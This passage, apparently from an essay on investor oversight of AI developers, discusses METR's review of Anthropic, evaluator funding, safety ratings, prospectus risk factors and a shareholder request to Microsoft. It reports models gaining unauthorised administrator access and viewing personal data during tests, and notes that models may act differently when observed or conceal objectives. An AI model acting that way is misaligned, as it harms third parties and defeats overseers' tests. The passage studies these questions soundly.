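Investors therefore got an informed outsider's judgement without most of the reasons for it, which is still more useful than the company's word. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic was less sure and called it plausible that it had passed that level. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. Readers of the public report alone could not have known that the judgement was so close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed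 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point is the most serious, because METR can report a problem but cannot stop a release. However, the published disagreement over the threshold suggests that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic.

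Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. No standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators whether or not other developers do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

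### Safety ratings and the prospectus

Independent ratings save investors some reading, but they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, grades developers partly on a survey. No company scored above a C+ in the institute's July 2025 index. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the government institutes and private testers that examined its o3 model before release. An investor can check those answers against the testers' own publications.

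After Anthropic revised its policy, SaferAI, another rating group, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and moved it into the "weak" category. A downgrade like this can alert a fund to a weaker promise that it would otherwise have missed.

Stanford's transparency index scores disclosure item by item. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero on the item about disclosing what it pays for licensed data. That item matters to publishers but has little to do with catastrophic risk. A fund that relies on a developer's total score could therefore reward it for openness about copyright rather than safety.

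Anthropic's prospectus contains more about severe risk than investors usually get. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic discloses in them that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

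A company is legally liable for these statements, as *The State of AI* points out, so it has reason not to understate the danger. But a long list of warnings also protects the company if something goes wrong, and it doesn't show investors how likely each event is. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing covers risks to shareholders but barely covers risks to everyone else. Chakravorti wants a second prospectus for the public, which a universal owner would also want.

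Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* suggests that investors look for disclosures about incidents, governance, testing and monitoring, and for signs that safeguards could slow releases. Those signs are the most direct evidence of restraint an investor can get, and a fund could ask the company which releases it delayed for safety reasons and for how long.

### The nearest thing to a tonne of carbon

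AI safety has no common unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Widely used accounting rules specify which emissions to count, so an auditor can check a company's reported emissions without deciding how dangerous climate change is.

Existing AI standards mostly describe procedures. Makinde and Lee list ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI that companies can be certified against, and a G7 reporting framework meant to make developers' safeguards comparable. Certification shows that a company has a management system, but not how its models behave. Counting incidents would come closer to measuring harm, but it could reward companies that don't look for incidents.

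The best available equivalent would be for outside evaluators to run a fixed set of tests on every developer's strongest model at about the same time. They could measure, for example, how often experts get dangerous help from a model despite its safeguards, or how often it breaks its instructions when it appears to be unobserved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an early attempt. In one month, METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

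But an AI model may behave better when it detects a test, whereas a power station doesn't burn less coal because an inspector is watching. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline, Nolan reports. Evaluators would also have to change the tests as developers learned to train for them, which would make scores hard to compare from year to year. Investors should use such scores to prompt questions rather than as targets.

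### One request, from letter to vote

Microsoft was not among the four companies in METR's pilot, and no founder controls its votes. In January 2027 a pension fund with a small stake could send its board this request:

> We ask the board to have an outside evaluator report publicly each year on whether Microsoft followed its safety framework for every AI model the framework covers, including models that only its staff use. The evaluator should have no financial stake in Microsoft and should choose its own tests. Microsoft may remove confidential details from the report, but the evaluator may say what kind of evidence Microsoft removed and whether the conclusions depend on it.

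The fund does not ask for a particular budget or delay, so Microsoft would find it harder to call the request micromanagement. The fund also holds Microsoft to its own published rules, which avoids an argument about how much safety is enough. At least one large shareholder, NBIM, publicly called for independent verification in 2023.

Good evidence of compliance would be a report on the evaluator's own website that names the models, gives the test results beside the framework's thresholds, and lists what Microsoft removed. It should also say how many people did the work, for how long, and what they could see. The fund can use METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic as a rough yardstick. Even in an earlier, narrower review, METR read five passages missing from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*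 (2026).

Microsoft could instead reply in March that a consultancy has reviewed its framework and found it robust. The consultants may have confirmed only that a policy exists and that staff filled in the forms. They may have tested the models on sale but not a stronger one in internal use, or Microsoft may have raised a threshold in the framework shortly before the review. The fund should ask for the consultants' terms of engagement, the list of models they tested, and the version of the framework in force when Microsoft released each one. OpenAI already describes its terms for outside testers in *Strengthening safety with external testing*, so it would be hard for Microsoft to argue that such terms must stay secret.

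If Microsoft won't supply these, the fund should treat the reply as a refusal and file the request as a shareholder proposal. The deadline for a December meeting is around the end of June, and Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027. In its supporting statement, the fund can quote the March letter and list what the consultants left out.

It should also tell Microsoft in advance that it will vote against the chair of the committee overseeing AI unless the board commissions the evaluation. BlackRock would risk its short-form filing status by saying that, but a fund with far less than 5% of the shares would not. If the board still refuses, the fund votes against that director in December, publishes its reason, and sends the same request to the committee's chair in January.
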